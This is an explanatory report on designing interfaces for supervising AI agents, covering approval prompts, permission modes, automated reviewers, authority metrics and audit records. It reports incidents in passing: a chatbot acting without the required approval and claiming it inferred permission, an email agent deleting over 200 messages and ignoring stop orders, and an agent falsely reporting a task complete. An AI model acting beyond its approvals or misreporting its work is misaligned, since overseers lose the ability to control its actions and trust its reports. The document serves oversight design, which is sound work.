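# Interface design for human oversight, approvals and audit of autonomous systems

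## Supervising automated systems: the people, the settings and the records

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does, allowing or refusing its actions, stepping in when it goes wrong, and finding out afterwards what happened. People have done this work in power stations, chemical plants and airliners for decades. Programmers and office workers now do it for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes the usual agent as a large language model joined to ordinary software that can call external tools. The model produces text, and the software turns some of it into actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

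The operator is the person who supervises an agent, whether or not they also set its task. Almost everything an operator knows about the agent comes through an interface, such as a settings page, an on-screen question, a progress display or a log.

Agents are useful because nobody has to spell out each step for them. This also means that nobody can list beforehand everything they might do, and testing before release cannot cover it all, so they need supervision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, conclude that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it runs. They are concerned about harms such as silently deleted files, unauthorised payments and leaks of private data.

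An office manager with no technical training, at a firm of thirty people, might supervise an agent that answers routine mail, books travel and pays invoices. Some of the agent's mistakes do little harm, such as a clumsy reply to a caterer, but money sent to the wrong account may never be recovered.

### One payment, from request to record

Suppose a printing firm mails an invoice for €1,840. The agent reads it and requests a payment. This request is a tool call, which specifies one action and its exact details, here the payee, amount, account number and date. The model cannot move the money itself. A separate program receives the tool call and determines whether it runs.

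Products differ in how they do this. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, publishes the order of checks in its kit for building agents, and the same order works for an invoice:

1. **Hooks.** These are small programs that a developer attaches to the agent. A hook can refuse a call or pass it on. The firm's hook might compare the account number with a list of known suppliers.
2. **Deny rules.** A match stops the call, whatever the other settings. The firm might forbid any payment above €10,000.
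3. **Ask rules.** A match sends the call to a person, even in the mode that otherwise skips approval.
4. **Permission mode.** This is a named setting that decides how many actions need approval, and from whom. One mode approves nearly every call that gets this far, another gives many calls to a reviewing model, and the default mode passes them on.
5. **Allow rules.** A match lets the call run without a question, for instance a payment under €200 to a known supplier.
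6. **The approval request.** If nothing has settled the call yet, the application's own code takes over and usually puts the question to a person. In the default mode a call that needs approval and gets none does not run. Engineers call this failing closed; a system that fails open would let the payment through.

If the call is approved, the software executes it and the bank receives the order. The system should keep an audit record, which shows who requested what, who or what decided, under which rules, and what happened next.

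Requests reach the operator only at the end of this path, so a manager who is never asked about the printing invoice cannot tell whether an allow rule or the permission mode approved the payment, or a hook blocked it. Only the settings can change what the software allows. The manager may type "never pay anyone new" into the chat, and the model will probably try to comply, but Anthropic warns in its guide to permissions that such instructions do not change what is allowed.

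### Three ways to decide an action

The yes or no on the invoice can come from a person, from an automated reviewer or from a standing rule.

A person who approves each action can use knowledge that no setting contains. The manager may remember that the printer botched the order and that the firm is disputing the bill. But approving each action takes attention. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that fell under a permission policy. They found no way to give that approval in advance.

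An automated reviewer is a model that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's actions in place of a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has an "auto mode" in which a second model checks actions such as shell commands and network requests before they run. This spares the operator most approval prompts. But the reviewer's judgement can vary from case to case, and attackers can adapt to it. Michael and Roesner also complain that operators often have little visibility into the reviewer or control over it.

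A standing rule is written in advance and allows a kind of action, forbids it or sends it to a person. It requires no attention from the operator when the action comes up and treats identical calls identically, but it covers only what its author foresaw. In Claude Code, a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which publishes code, does not catch the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push". An office rule about "invoices" could miss a bill headed "payment reminder".

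A single approval request in Claude Code can offer all three ways of deciding. It shows a short description, the exact command and up to four answers. "Yes" approves only that action. "Yes, and don't ask again" usually creates a standing rule, which for a command applies to every later session in the same project. "Yes, and switch to auto mode" turns on the automated reviewer, and the last answer is "No". A person who only wants to get on with the work can therefore change how later actions are decided with one keystroke.

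Labels can also mislead. When Michael and Roesner examined the Claude chatbot, it offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission, but it sometimes went ahead without asking under "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft, and a tag in the browser's developer console, where an office manager would not look, showed that no person had approved the step. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this behaviour off except by cutting off the tool.

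Yan tested all three approaches with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the task. Rules that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either a person or a model judging each action, a result that *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises as counter-intuitive. People had also explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred, so having a human write the rules or answer the questions does not in itself make either method safe.

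### Who writes the settings, who lives with them, who reads the record

In the office, an IT contractor set up the agent in spring, chose the permission mode, wrote the rules and left. The manager, who is the operator, answers the questions that result from those choices but has never seen most of the choices themselves. In January the firm's accountant, acting as auditor, opens the audit record to find out why a payment went to an account that nobody recognises. The accountant has to reconstruct both the contractor's rules, which cover categories of action, and the manager's decisions, which are made one payment at a time.

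Larger organisations split the work of writing settings among more people. Claude Code reads settings from the company, the team and each user, and combines their entries for its automated reviewer. A user cannot delete the company's entries, but Anthropic notes that a user's "allow" entry can override one of the company's softer blocks. An administrator who reads only the company's file therefore does not know what the reviewer will allow on a given machine.

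Sometimes one person holds two of these roles, and the roles conflict. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an agent both benefits from it and oversees it. For example, the manager wants the invoices processed by Friday but is also supposed to stop a bad one.

Technical training only partly helps people understand the agents they supervise. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. The practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could inspect, such as outputs, changed files and logs, and were much less sure how the agents used data or what they did behind the scenes. An office manager without technical training starts with fewer of those clues.

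### What supervision does to attention and skill

Research on older automation explains why capable people supervise badly. Five ideas from it recur in the work on agents.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, Bainbridge argued that a designer who automates everything a machine can do leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators lose skill without practice, so a former expert may perform like a beginner when taking over a plant that is behaving abnormally. Vigilance experiments had also found that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a nearly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, since they could copy down figures without taking them in.

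Bainbridge's more serious objection was that it is illogical for a plant to install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this checking an impossible task, since the operator can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge added that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give people the least practice.

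Not all of this applies to office work. Plant operators might have seconds to respond, while most invoices can wait for hours, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when not rushed. The loss of skill applies better, since a manager who has not checked an invoice by hand for a year will be slower to notice an odd one. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to agents in the same way, though they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

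**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one of the report's experiments, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could err and that the other instruments never did.

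The students showed this bias even though, on average, they rated the aid as less reliable than it was. The aid still helped overall. Across all 100 events, students who had it responded correctly an average of 88.67 times, compared with 83.68 for those without it. These were novices in a laboratory with little to lose, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that experts show the bias too and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

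**Habituation** is a "decreased response to repeated stimulation" (Groves and Thompson, 1970). *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured it outside the laboratory. For three weeks, 102 students installed phone apps from a store the researchers had built. They were told to reject any app that requested permission to do such things as charge their credit card or record from the microphone. They rejected 87% of these apps at the start and 64% at the end. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the figure fell to 55%. They saw fewer than five warnings a day. The related problem with agents is called approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar approval requests. A busy agent can produce five such requests within minutes.

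**Situation awareness** means perceiving and understanding what matters in the system and its surroundings at a given time, and it usually includes some sense of what will happen next. The term became common through research on pilots, notably Mica Endsley's. Situation awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A manager who receives an approval request doesn't have this time to prepare. The request may arrive between two phone calls, and the payment may look normal if the manager doesn't know that the agent paid the same supplier on Tuesday.

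**Mode confusion** occurs when a person acts as though a system were in one mode while it is in another. It contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude when doing so also switched the aircraft into a descent mode with the engines at idle, and the crew discovered this about ten seconds before impact. Permission modes can also change indirectly. In Anthropic's kit, switching a session in auto mode to a model that does not support auto mode returns the session to the default mode, and switching the model back does not restore auto mode. The software reports the change, and an operator who misses it is still on the safe side, with more questions than expected. In the opposite case, the agent would pay a bill while the manager still expected to be asked first.

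### What an operator has to see

These findings matter for responsibility as well as performance. When the accountant finds the strange payment, the log may show that the manager clicked "Yes", but whether that click was a decision depends on what the manager could see at the time. An operator can answer for a decision only if its authority, content and consequences are visible when it is made. A complete record helps the accountant in January, but it can't make up for information the manager lacked when approving the payment in June.

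Authority is the power to bring about an outcome under the system's rules. The manager needs to know whether the payment waits for an answer, whether anyone else can release it, and whether "Yes" covers one payment or all later ones like it. Content means the exact action, so the manager needs to see the account number as well as the supplier's name. Consequences include whether anyone can undo the step, so a hotel booking with free cancellation deserves less thought than a bank transfer. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied already tried to decide on such grounds, considering an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. Mitchell and colleagues complain that vendors urge users to review and double-check but give them almost no means to do it well, at a time when laws such as the EU's AI Act also rely on human oversight.

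Claude Code partly meets this demand. It offers "don't ask again" only when the request can display everything the new rule would allow, so the operator can see how much authority they are granting. The option to switch to auto mode cannot include such a list, because nobody can specify in advance everything a reviewing model will approve.

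## Finding out what the settings really allow

An operator who wants to know what an agent may do usually opens the settings page, but it shows only part of the answer. Whether the agent can pay a stranger also depends on rules in files the operator has never opened, on answers the operator gave months ago, and on what the software does when one of its checks is missing. Realised authority is what a participant can actually do under the combined effect of the settings and these other factors, whatever the settings are called.

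### Rules wider than their authors meant

People have a reason to write broad allow rules, because each rule spares them repeated questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking them. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do nearly anything the user could do on the computer. About 5% of users had allowed all shell commands. Another 43% had allowed any command that starts a programming-language interpreter such as Python. Anthropic counts these rules as equivalent in practice to allowing everything, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, they cover nearly everyone who had written a rule.

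Other habits had the same effect. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic published these numbers while arguing for its automated reviewer, so it had a motive to make hand-written rules look bad. The numbers also describe users of a programmer's tool, and office managers write fewer rules. But the mistake is not limited to programmers, because people write a rule with the command on the screen in mind, while the rule covers a whole category of commands.

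A list of exceptions can make a wide rule look narrow. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, a 2026 social-science study, includes a settings file for Claude Code that allows every shell command and then forbids a few by name, with the stated aim of blocking all web access. To check that the file achieves this, a reader would have to know every other program on the machine that can reach the web, and how the file's sandbox, which limits what running programs can touch, treats each of them.

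Shared files reveal little of this. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 agent setups in public code repositories and found that only 2.5% gave broad permission to execute commands. The two studies count different things, but part of the gap is probably because repositories hold the rules a team has chosen to share, while many people keep their own rules on their own machines.

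In auto mode, Claude Code also suspends any allow rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because such a rule would let commands skip the reviewing model. It leaves the settings file unchanged, and the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who leaves auto mode to approve actions personally may therefore see fewer approval prompts than expected because of an old rule they forgot.

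### Approvals that pile up

Operators create many rules without thinking of them as rules. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" are not in themselves evidence that a person wants the same decision made for them in future. Codex and Copilot CLI, two other coding agents, do distinguish approving a single request from granting approval for the session or longer, but this helps only if the operator notices the difference while clicking.

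*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) proposes a way to measure the accumulation. Take the actions that would need approval on a fresh installation, and ask what fraction of them would run silently after *h* ordinary tasks:

CHE(*h*) = Pr[ action allowed after *h* tasks | same action not allowed at the start ]

CHE stands for conditional history exposure. The condition after the bar leaves out actions that never needed approval, so CHE measures only the permissions that past answers have added. Suppose that 50 of the actions the office agent might take in July would have required approval on the day the contractor installed it. If 20 of them now go through without it, the exposure is 20/50, or 0.4. Exposure can grow this way even when every task is legitimate and every approval sensible.

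The paper applied the measure to four approval schemes modelled on real products, using a benchmark of command-line tasks to represent ordinary work. Exposure grew differently in each, depending on how broadly the scheme reuses an approval and how much later work resembles earlier work. An office with repetitive work therefore has the most to gain from remembered approvals, but authority also accumulates fastest there.

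### Labels that promise more than they do

Michael and Roesner tested the labels on five commercial agents using a procedure that any designer can copy. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a dedicated account, looked through the menus, and granted a few permissions. Then they asked for tasks that those permissions should allow and repeated the tasks in a fresh session under every available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and tried again.

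With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", a model sometimes approved an email draft without announcing it. Michael and Roesner reproduced the problem on at least three occasions in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. When they asked Claude why it had gone ahead, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

ChatGPT's agent mode, which drives a remote browser, had no permission settings. Without asking, it took steps that required permission in chat mode, such as opening Gmail. A user who had carefully set the chat permissions might reasonably assume that they also applied in agent mode.

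Codex was more open, with a visible switch for its automated reviewer. The switch is off by default, and a user who turns it on can turn it off again at any time. But it covers every tool in the session, so a user cannot have the model review file edits while reviewing outgoing mail themselves.

Hidden checks can also make an agent stricter than its settings suggest. ChatGPT refused to send a harmless test email because the wording resembled an attack. This is safer than being unexpectedly lenient, but the user still could not have predicted the refusal from the settings.

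All five agents are closed products, so Michael and Roesner could judge them only from outside, and the companies may have changed them since. Their results support the need to test labels, but are a less reliable guide to what any one label means today.

Defaults can also change. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic switched new Claude Code sessions to auto mode for individual and team subscribers who had not set another default. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users received a notice, but if an operator dismissed it and changed nothing, a model now makes decisions that a person used to make.

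### Grants that nobody can take back

An operator who discovers that a permission is too broad will want to withdraw it. Michael and Roesner found no way to do this in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Once a session had permission to read or delete files in a folder, it kept that permission. New sessions started without it, but older sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. The only permanent remedies they found were the operating system's own controls, where available, and uninstalling the app. They note that Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents also reported missing or deceptive options for revoking permissions.

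Researchers have neglected the problem too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep memory between tasks, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them while the agent runs, letting them expire, or establishing later whether they were still current when the agent acted. Agents that forget everything between tasks avoid the problem because they lose their permissions too. The office agent is useful partly because it remembers its suppliers from month to month, but it can also remember an approval for a temporary project long after the project has ended.

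### Instructions that nothing enforces

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages mail and calendars. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), Yue told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when Yue connected it to her real inbox, it deleted more than 200 messages. Screenshots described by Krebs on Security (2026) show Yue ordering it by instant message to stop, with no effect, and she eventually ran to the computer it was running on.

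Yue called this a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the full inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the trial, and mentions "compaction effects". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier text with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it.

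The OECD's incident monitor, in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), classes the event as a malfunction in which the agent ignored a critical safety rule, which suggests that the software contained such a rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws a more useful lesson, that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. A deny rule on the mail tool would have worked at any inbox size, because the model would not have had to remember it.

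Compaction seems most likely to drop this kind of instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) studied real sessions between users and coding agents and found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than instructions about what to build. Yet in separate benchmark tests, forcing compaction barely changed the task scores of models with very large context limits. An operator who judges the agent by its results would not notice the missing restrictions, because the work continues as before. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that the agent can then make forbidden tool calls, disclose information the user wanted withheld, or skip verification steps.

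Programming teams often write such instructions into a rules file that the agent reads at the start. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents, with approval requests switched off. The results do not show whether the file helps. Where a technical barrier was in place, agents tried to cross it in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the file and twice with it, which is too few to judge the file's effect. None of the agents produced the type of bug the author was looking for, with or without the file. One agent that had the file reported its task complete even though it failed most of the hidden tests.

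The office manager can't tell whether an agent is following a request or is restricted by a rule until the request drops out of the summary.

### Checks that let everything through when they break

A rule can be narrow, current and correctly labelled and still have no effect if the program that applies it is missing. NovaFabric is open-source software that records what agents do. It also checks certain requests, such as those to export evidence or move a new version of an agent into production, against written policies. It relies on a separate program, Open Policy Agent, to evaluate those policies. If Open Policy Agent is not installed, NovaFabric issues a warning and then allows every request (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026).

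The stand-in is there for convenience, so that the software stays usable on a machine without the policy program. The one deliberate exception is that a person acting alone cannot move anything into production until the policy program is present, because NovaFabric does not count the stand-in's automatic "allow" as a real decision. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also tells regulated organisations to install the program and treat the warning as a configuration error.

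The documentation is candid about this, but only people who watch for the warning will see it. An auditor who reads the policy files will find sound rules and may conclude that exports are under control.

The opposite principle is to fail closed, which means an action goes ahead only if every check that applies to it has positively allowed it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) uses this design and traces the old principle behind it to the "fail-safe defaults" of the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. One broken component could hold up all the firm's invoices, and someone will then want to switch the check off. The disruption is usually worth accepting for payments, but may not be for sorting newsletters. Either way, an operator should be able to see next to each rule whether the program that enforces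 it is running.

### What the public documents leave out

When a settings page is unclear, manuals and papers rarely resolve the uncertainty. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Only 17 of the 63 stated clearly where the agent's authority ended. Another 38 did so in part, and 8 left it unclear. More of the documents, 40, clearly described the tools the agent uses to act.

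The documents typically mentioned limited permissions without explaining how a request in ordinary language maps onto them, or called an action high-risk without naming the check that follows. Only 6 documents clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, 2 a way to undo the action, and 1 a way for an affected person to challenge it.

One person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their technical detail, so the counts do not describe agent systems in general. The systems may also have controls that their makers never published. But an operator choosing a product can consult only the published material, and even these detailed documents usually left the limits of authority unclear.

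### Measuring who can bring about what

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measurement that identifies which participants would have to act for each important result to happen, regardless of what the settings are called.

The measurement starts from a fixed list of outcomes, called a portfolio. An outcome is a completed result with a definite target, such as "€1,840 reaches the printing firm's account". Requesting and approving the payment are contributions to that outcome, not outcomes themselves. The participants, whom Chen and colleagues call principals, are the people and models that hold permissions and whose contributions can be told apart. In the office they are the agent, the manager and perhaps an automated reviewer.

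A group of participants is sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let its members bring it about without anyone else. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would make it insufficient. Three versions of the office show the difference:

- The agent has no access to payments. No coalition can pay the printer through the system.
- The agent has a payment tool and needs no approval. The minimal coalition is {agent}.
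- The agent can only request payments, and the manager must approve them. The minimal coalition is {agent, manager}.

In the last version, the group would still be sufficient if the accountant were added, but it would not be minimal, because the payment can be made without the accountant.

The same settings can produce different situations as the agent starts helpers or closes sessions, so Chen and colleagues collect the minimal coalitions from every situation the settings permit. If the agent can pay alone in any of them, the outcome requires only one participant, however many people have to agree in the others.

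Three numbers summarise the result. System authority, *v*, is the share of the portfolio that the system can bring about at all:

*v* = (outcomes with at least one coalition) / (all outcomes in the portfolio)

Authority separation, *m̄*, is the average number of participants required. If *m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome *x*, then

*m̄* = (sum of *m*(*x*) over the achievable outcomes) / (number of achievable outcomes)

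Principal authority, *a*(*p*), describes a single participant *p*. Let *d*(*p*, *x*) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition for *x* that includes *p*. Then, for a portfolio of *n* outcomes,

*a*(*p*) = (1/*n*) × (sum over all outcomes of 1/*d*(*p*, *x*))

An outcome that *p* can bring about alone adds 1 to the sum, and one that needs *p* and somebody else adds 1/2. An outcome adds 0 if *p* belongs to no minimal coalition for it.

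The participants' scores need not add up to 1, because they measure capacity, not shares of a fixed amount. If the office installs another agent that can also pay alone, both agents score 1 for that payment, and the firm has another holder of the same authority but no additional check. If instead the manager must approve the payment, the agent and the manager score 1/2 each. Chen and colleagues call the first arrangement replication and the second separation.

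### What the measurement found in three products

Chen and colleagues compiled 599 outcomes, such as deleting files, reading credentials and changing business records. They then analysed 13 configurations of three coding agents by reading the source code and running experiments in simulated environments.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has three modes. In "Ask for approval", the user reviews certain actions. In "Approve for me", a model called Guardian reviews them instead. "Full Access" removes the review but lets the agent reach only two more outcomes, 599 instead of 597.

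The real change is in who has to take part. In both reviewed modes, 318 outcomes need one participant and 279 need two:

*m̄* = (318 + 2 × 279) / 597 = 876 / 597 = 1.467

In "Ask for approval", the agent's own authority is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764 and the user's is (279/2)/599 = 0.233. Under Full Access, every outcome needs only the agent, so *m̄* = 599/599 = 1 and the agent's own authority rises to 1. A more informative name for the mode would make clear that the agent no longer needs the user.

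The two reviewed modes have the same system authority and the same separation, although under "Approve for me" no person decides anything. Only principal authority shows this difference. In that mode, the second participant is Guardian, a model that replaces the user as reviewer. Its principal authority is 0.457, almost twice the user's under "Ask for approval", because besides reviewing it can bring about 134 outcomes by itself, 104 of them reads.

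OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a Build mode for doing work and a Plan mode intended mainly for planning. Chen and colleagues found that both modes reach the same 537 outcomes (*v* = 0.896), and that each outcome needs only one participant. The user's authority is zero in both modes. A user would expect Plan mode to be more limited because the main agent cannot use the ordinary file-editing tool, but shell commands and helper agents remain available. Even a helper meant only for exploring code could bring about all 537 outcomes alone.

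Google's Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, but its limits are very different and fit the name. It removes shell access altogether, and the number of achievable outcomes drops from 552 to 76.

Gemini's other modes allow the same 552 outcomes but differ in how many people they require. The default mode requires the user's confirmation for 473 of them, and the most permissive mode, Yolo, for only 7. Adding a reviewing model to Yolo raises separation from 1.013 to 1.993 without making any outcome unreachable. In theory, a designer can therefore add a check without reducing what the agent can accomplish.

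The measure counts careless and careful reviewers the same. This is a serious limit, given that paid testers in an Anthropic experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A separation of 2 means only that someone had the chance to refuse. The numbers also don't account for how likely or harmful each outcome is, and they apply only to the versions tested. Because the analysts may have overlooked a route, *v* is a lower bound on what the system can do, and each outcome's required participation is an upper bound on how many participants it needs.

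### Five outcomes in the office

An office needs far fewer than 599 outcomes. The manager, with the contractor's help, can start with five that would matter if they went wrong, and write down who could cause each one through the agent. The following example is invented, but each of its faults follows a pattern described above.

| Outcome | What the settings page suggests | What the settings really allow | With approvals bypassed |
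|---|---|---|---|
| €150 reaches a known supplier | agent | agent | agent |
| The printer's €1,840 invoice is paid at once | agent + manager | agent + manager | agent |
| €150 reaches a company nobody has vetted | agent + manager | agent | agent |
| The client list goes to an outside address | agent + manager | agent | agent |
| A single payment of €12,000 leaves the account | nobody | nobody | nobody |
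| **System authority, *v*** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Authority separation, *m̄*** | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| **Agent's authority** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **Manager's authority** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The settings page marks payments to new suppliers "Needs approval". But the rule that lets small payments through relies on a spreadsheet of known suppliers, which the contractor allowed the agent to edit so it could keep addresses up to date. The agent can therefore make a company "known" without anyone vetting it. The client list is exposed because the manager clicked "don't ask again" on a message to a caterer in March, and the resulting rule covers all outgoing mail.

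In the column for what the settings really allow, four of the five outcomes are possible, so *v* = 4/5. Three need one participant and one needs two, so *m̄* = (1 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.25. The agent's authority is (1 + 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.70. The manager is needed only for the printer's invoice, so the manager's authority is (1/2)/5 = 0.10, a third of the value calculated from the settings page.

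System authority is the same in all three columns, so a list of what the agent "can do" would show no difference between them. The firm's deny rule blocks the €12,000 payment even when approvals are bypassed. If the contractor replaced the manager with an automated reviewer, separation would stay at 1.25 but the manager's authority would fall to zero.

The two rows where the settings page is wrong are more useful to the manager than the averages. Both are easy to fix. The contractor can stop the agent from editing the supplier list without approval, and the manager can limit the mail rule to the caterer. Separation then rises to 1.75, the value the settings page suggested.

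Reading settings will not uncover every such case. The contractor can try to produce the outcomes with a test account and invented clients, in a fresh session under each mode, and then withdraw a permission and try again, as Michael and Roesner did. A failed attempt proves only that the route tried was closed, so the tester should also ask which other tools could produce the same result.

### Settings as reviewed files, and what the interface must add

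Settings files are worth keeping, even though the examples above show settings hidden in them. People can compare a text file with last month's version, have a colleague review it before it takes effect, test it and restore it, whereas a switch on a settings page often allows none of this.

Software engineers have long used configuration management for this kind of control. They identify each item that affects a system's behaviour, control changes to it, record its current state, and verify that the system matches the approved version, called the baseline. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes extending this practice to agents. It also keeps the approved configuration separate from any particular run, so that someone can compare the settings the firm intended with those the agent actually ran under. An accountant investigating a June payment the following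 January would find a record of June's settings more useful than a perfect copy of the current ones.

Written policies also allow checks that a row of switches does not. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes commands in NovaFabric that explain a policy decision, test a policy and sign it. The contractor could keep a test confirming that a €12,000 payment is refused, and run it after every change. Tallam regards policy languages of this kind as expressive and open to analysis, but points out that the usual engines evaluate one request at a time. They do not by themselves keep track of the fact that the agent read a confidential file ten minutes ago, which may be the reason to stop an otherwise ordinary email.

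The benefits depend on people reviewing the files, and often they don't. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 58% of the agent configuration files in its sample of public repositories had never changed after they were first committed. Some may have needed no changes, and many are new, but agent configuration files also changed less often than automation files in the same repositories, even after adjusting for age. About 10% of the files were exact copies of files elsewhere, and three quarters of the matching pairs were between different organisations, so teams evidently copy settings from outside their own. Fewer than 1% of the files declared any permission limits, though the paper describes its detection method as fragile.

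Even specialists can misread the syntax. Kapner and colleagues checked their scanner's results with an independent mechanical audit, and both programs made the same error about a documented exception in the permission rules. An office manager therefore shouldn't have to interpret the file.

The interface therefore has to translate the settings into outcomes described in the manager's own terms. It should show who can bring about each outcome: the agent alone, the agent with the manager's approval, the agent with a reviewing model's approval, or nobody. Each entry should also give the source of that answer, as in "The agent can email anyone without asking, because of your answer on 3 March." A button beside the entry should end the permission in old sessions as well as new ones. Remembered approvals need expiry dates, and inactive rules need to appear with the mode that would activate them.

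The interface should list requests typed into the chat separately from enforced rules and mark them as instructions the agent will try to follow. If the manager writes "never delete mail", the interface can offer to make this an enforced rule and show which actions it would stop. If the program that enforces a rule is missing, the rule's entry should read "not being enforced", where the manager already looks.

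Changes to the settings need the same translation before they take effect. A contractor reviewing a new settings file sees one added line that lets the agent edit a spreadsheet. The manager should see that this change will let the agent pay unvetted companies up to €200 without asking, and should be able to refuse it. To work this out automatically, software has to follow every route to an outcome. Chen and colleagues did this for 599 outcomes using source-code analysis and experiments, which is far more work than a small firm can do at each update. For a handful of important outcomes, the vendor or contractor could maintain the tests and run them whenever a rule, a default or the agent itself changes.

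## Choosing which actions a person must approve

Once a manager knows what the agent can actually do, they must decide which actions need a person's approval. Asking about every action can be less safe than it seems, because each request uses up attention that a later, more important one may need. Designers have four main options, which most products combine: ask about every action, ask only about risky or irreversible ones, ask once about a whole plan, or leave routine actions to an automated reviewer.

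### What each option lets a person catch

Approving every action shows the manager the exact details, including the account number on each payment, but it leads to fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have called this fatigue a core vulnerability. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks for approval after taking an irreversible step, the person has only received a notification.

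Requiring approval only for riskier actions lets people focus on the decisions that most need their attention. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk steps such as moving around a website, while high-impact ones generally need a preview or explicit approval. Reversibility is often easier to judge than risk. A manager may not know how often the agent misreads invoices but can quickly check whether a hotel refunds cancellations. Designers can also make more actions reversible by having the agent produce drafts, do trial runs and move files to a recycle bin.

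The Singapore Consensus describes three levels of oversight that OpenAI used for Operator, its browser agent. Users confirm actions with real-world consequences and actively watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and the agent declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers "return of control", which lets the person change an action's details before it runs. A manager could use this to correct an account number instead of refusing the whole payment.

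An action's risk depends on more than its type. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes calls that an agent has permission to make but should still wait, such as a software release after hours or a series of acceptable actions that together exceed a limit. Ten payments of €190 would each pass the office's €200 rule, but together they would exceed the printer's invoice. In the paper's design, the software holds such a call and refuses it if nobody answers in time. The paper's benchmark did not cover cumulative limits or lasting human approval, so this part of the design remains untested.

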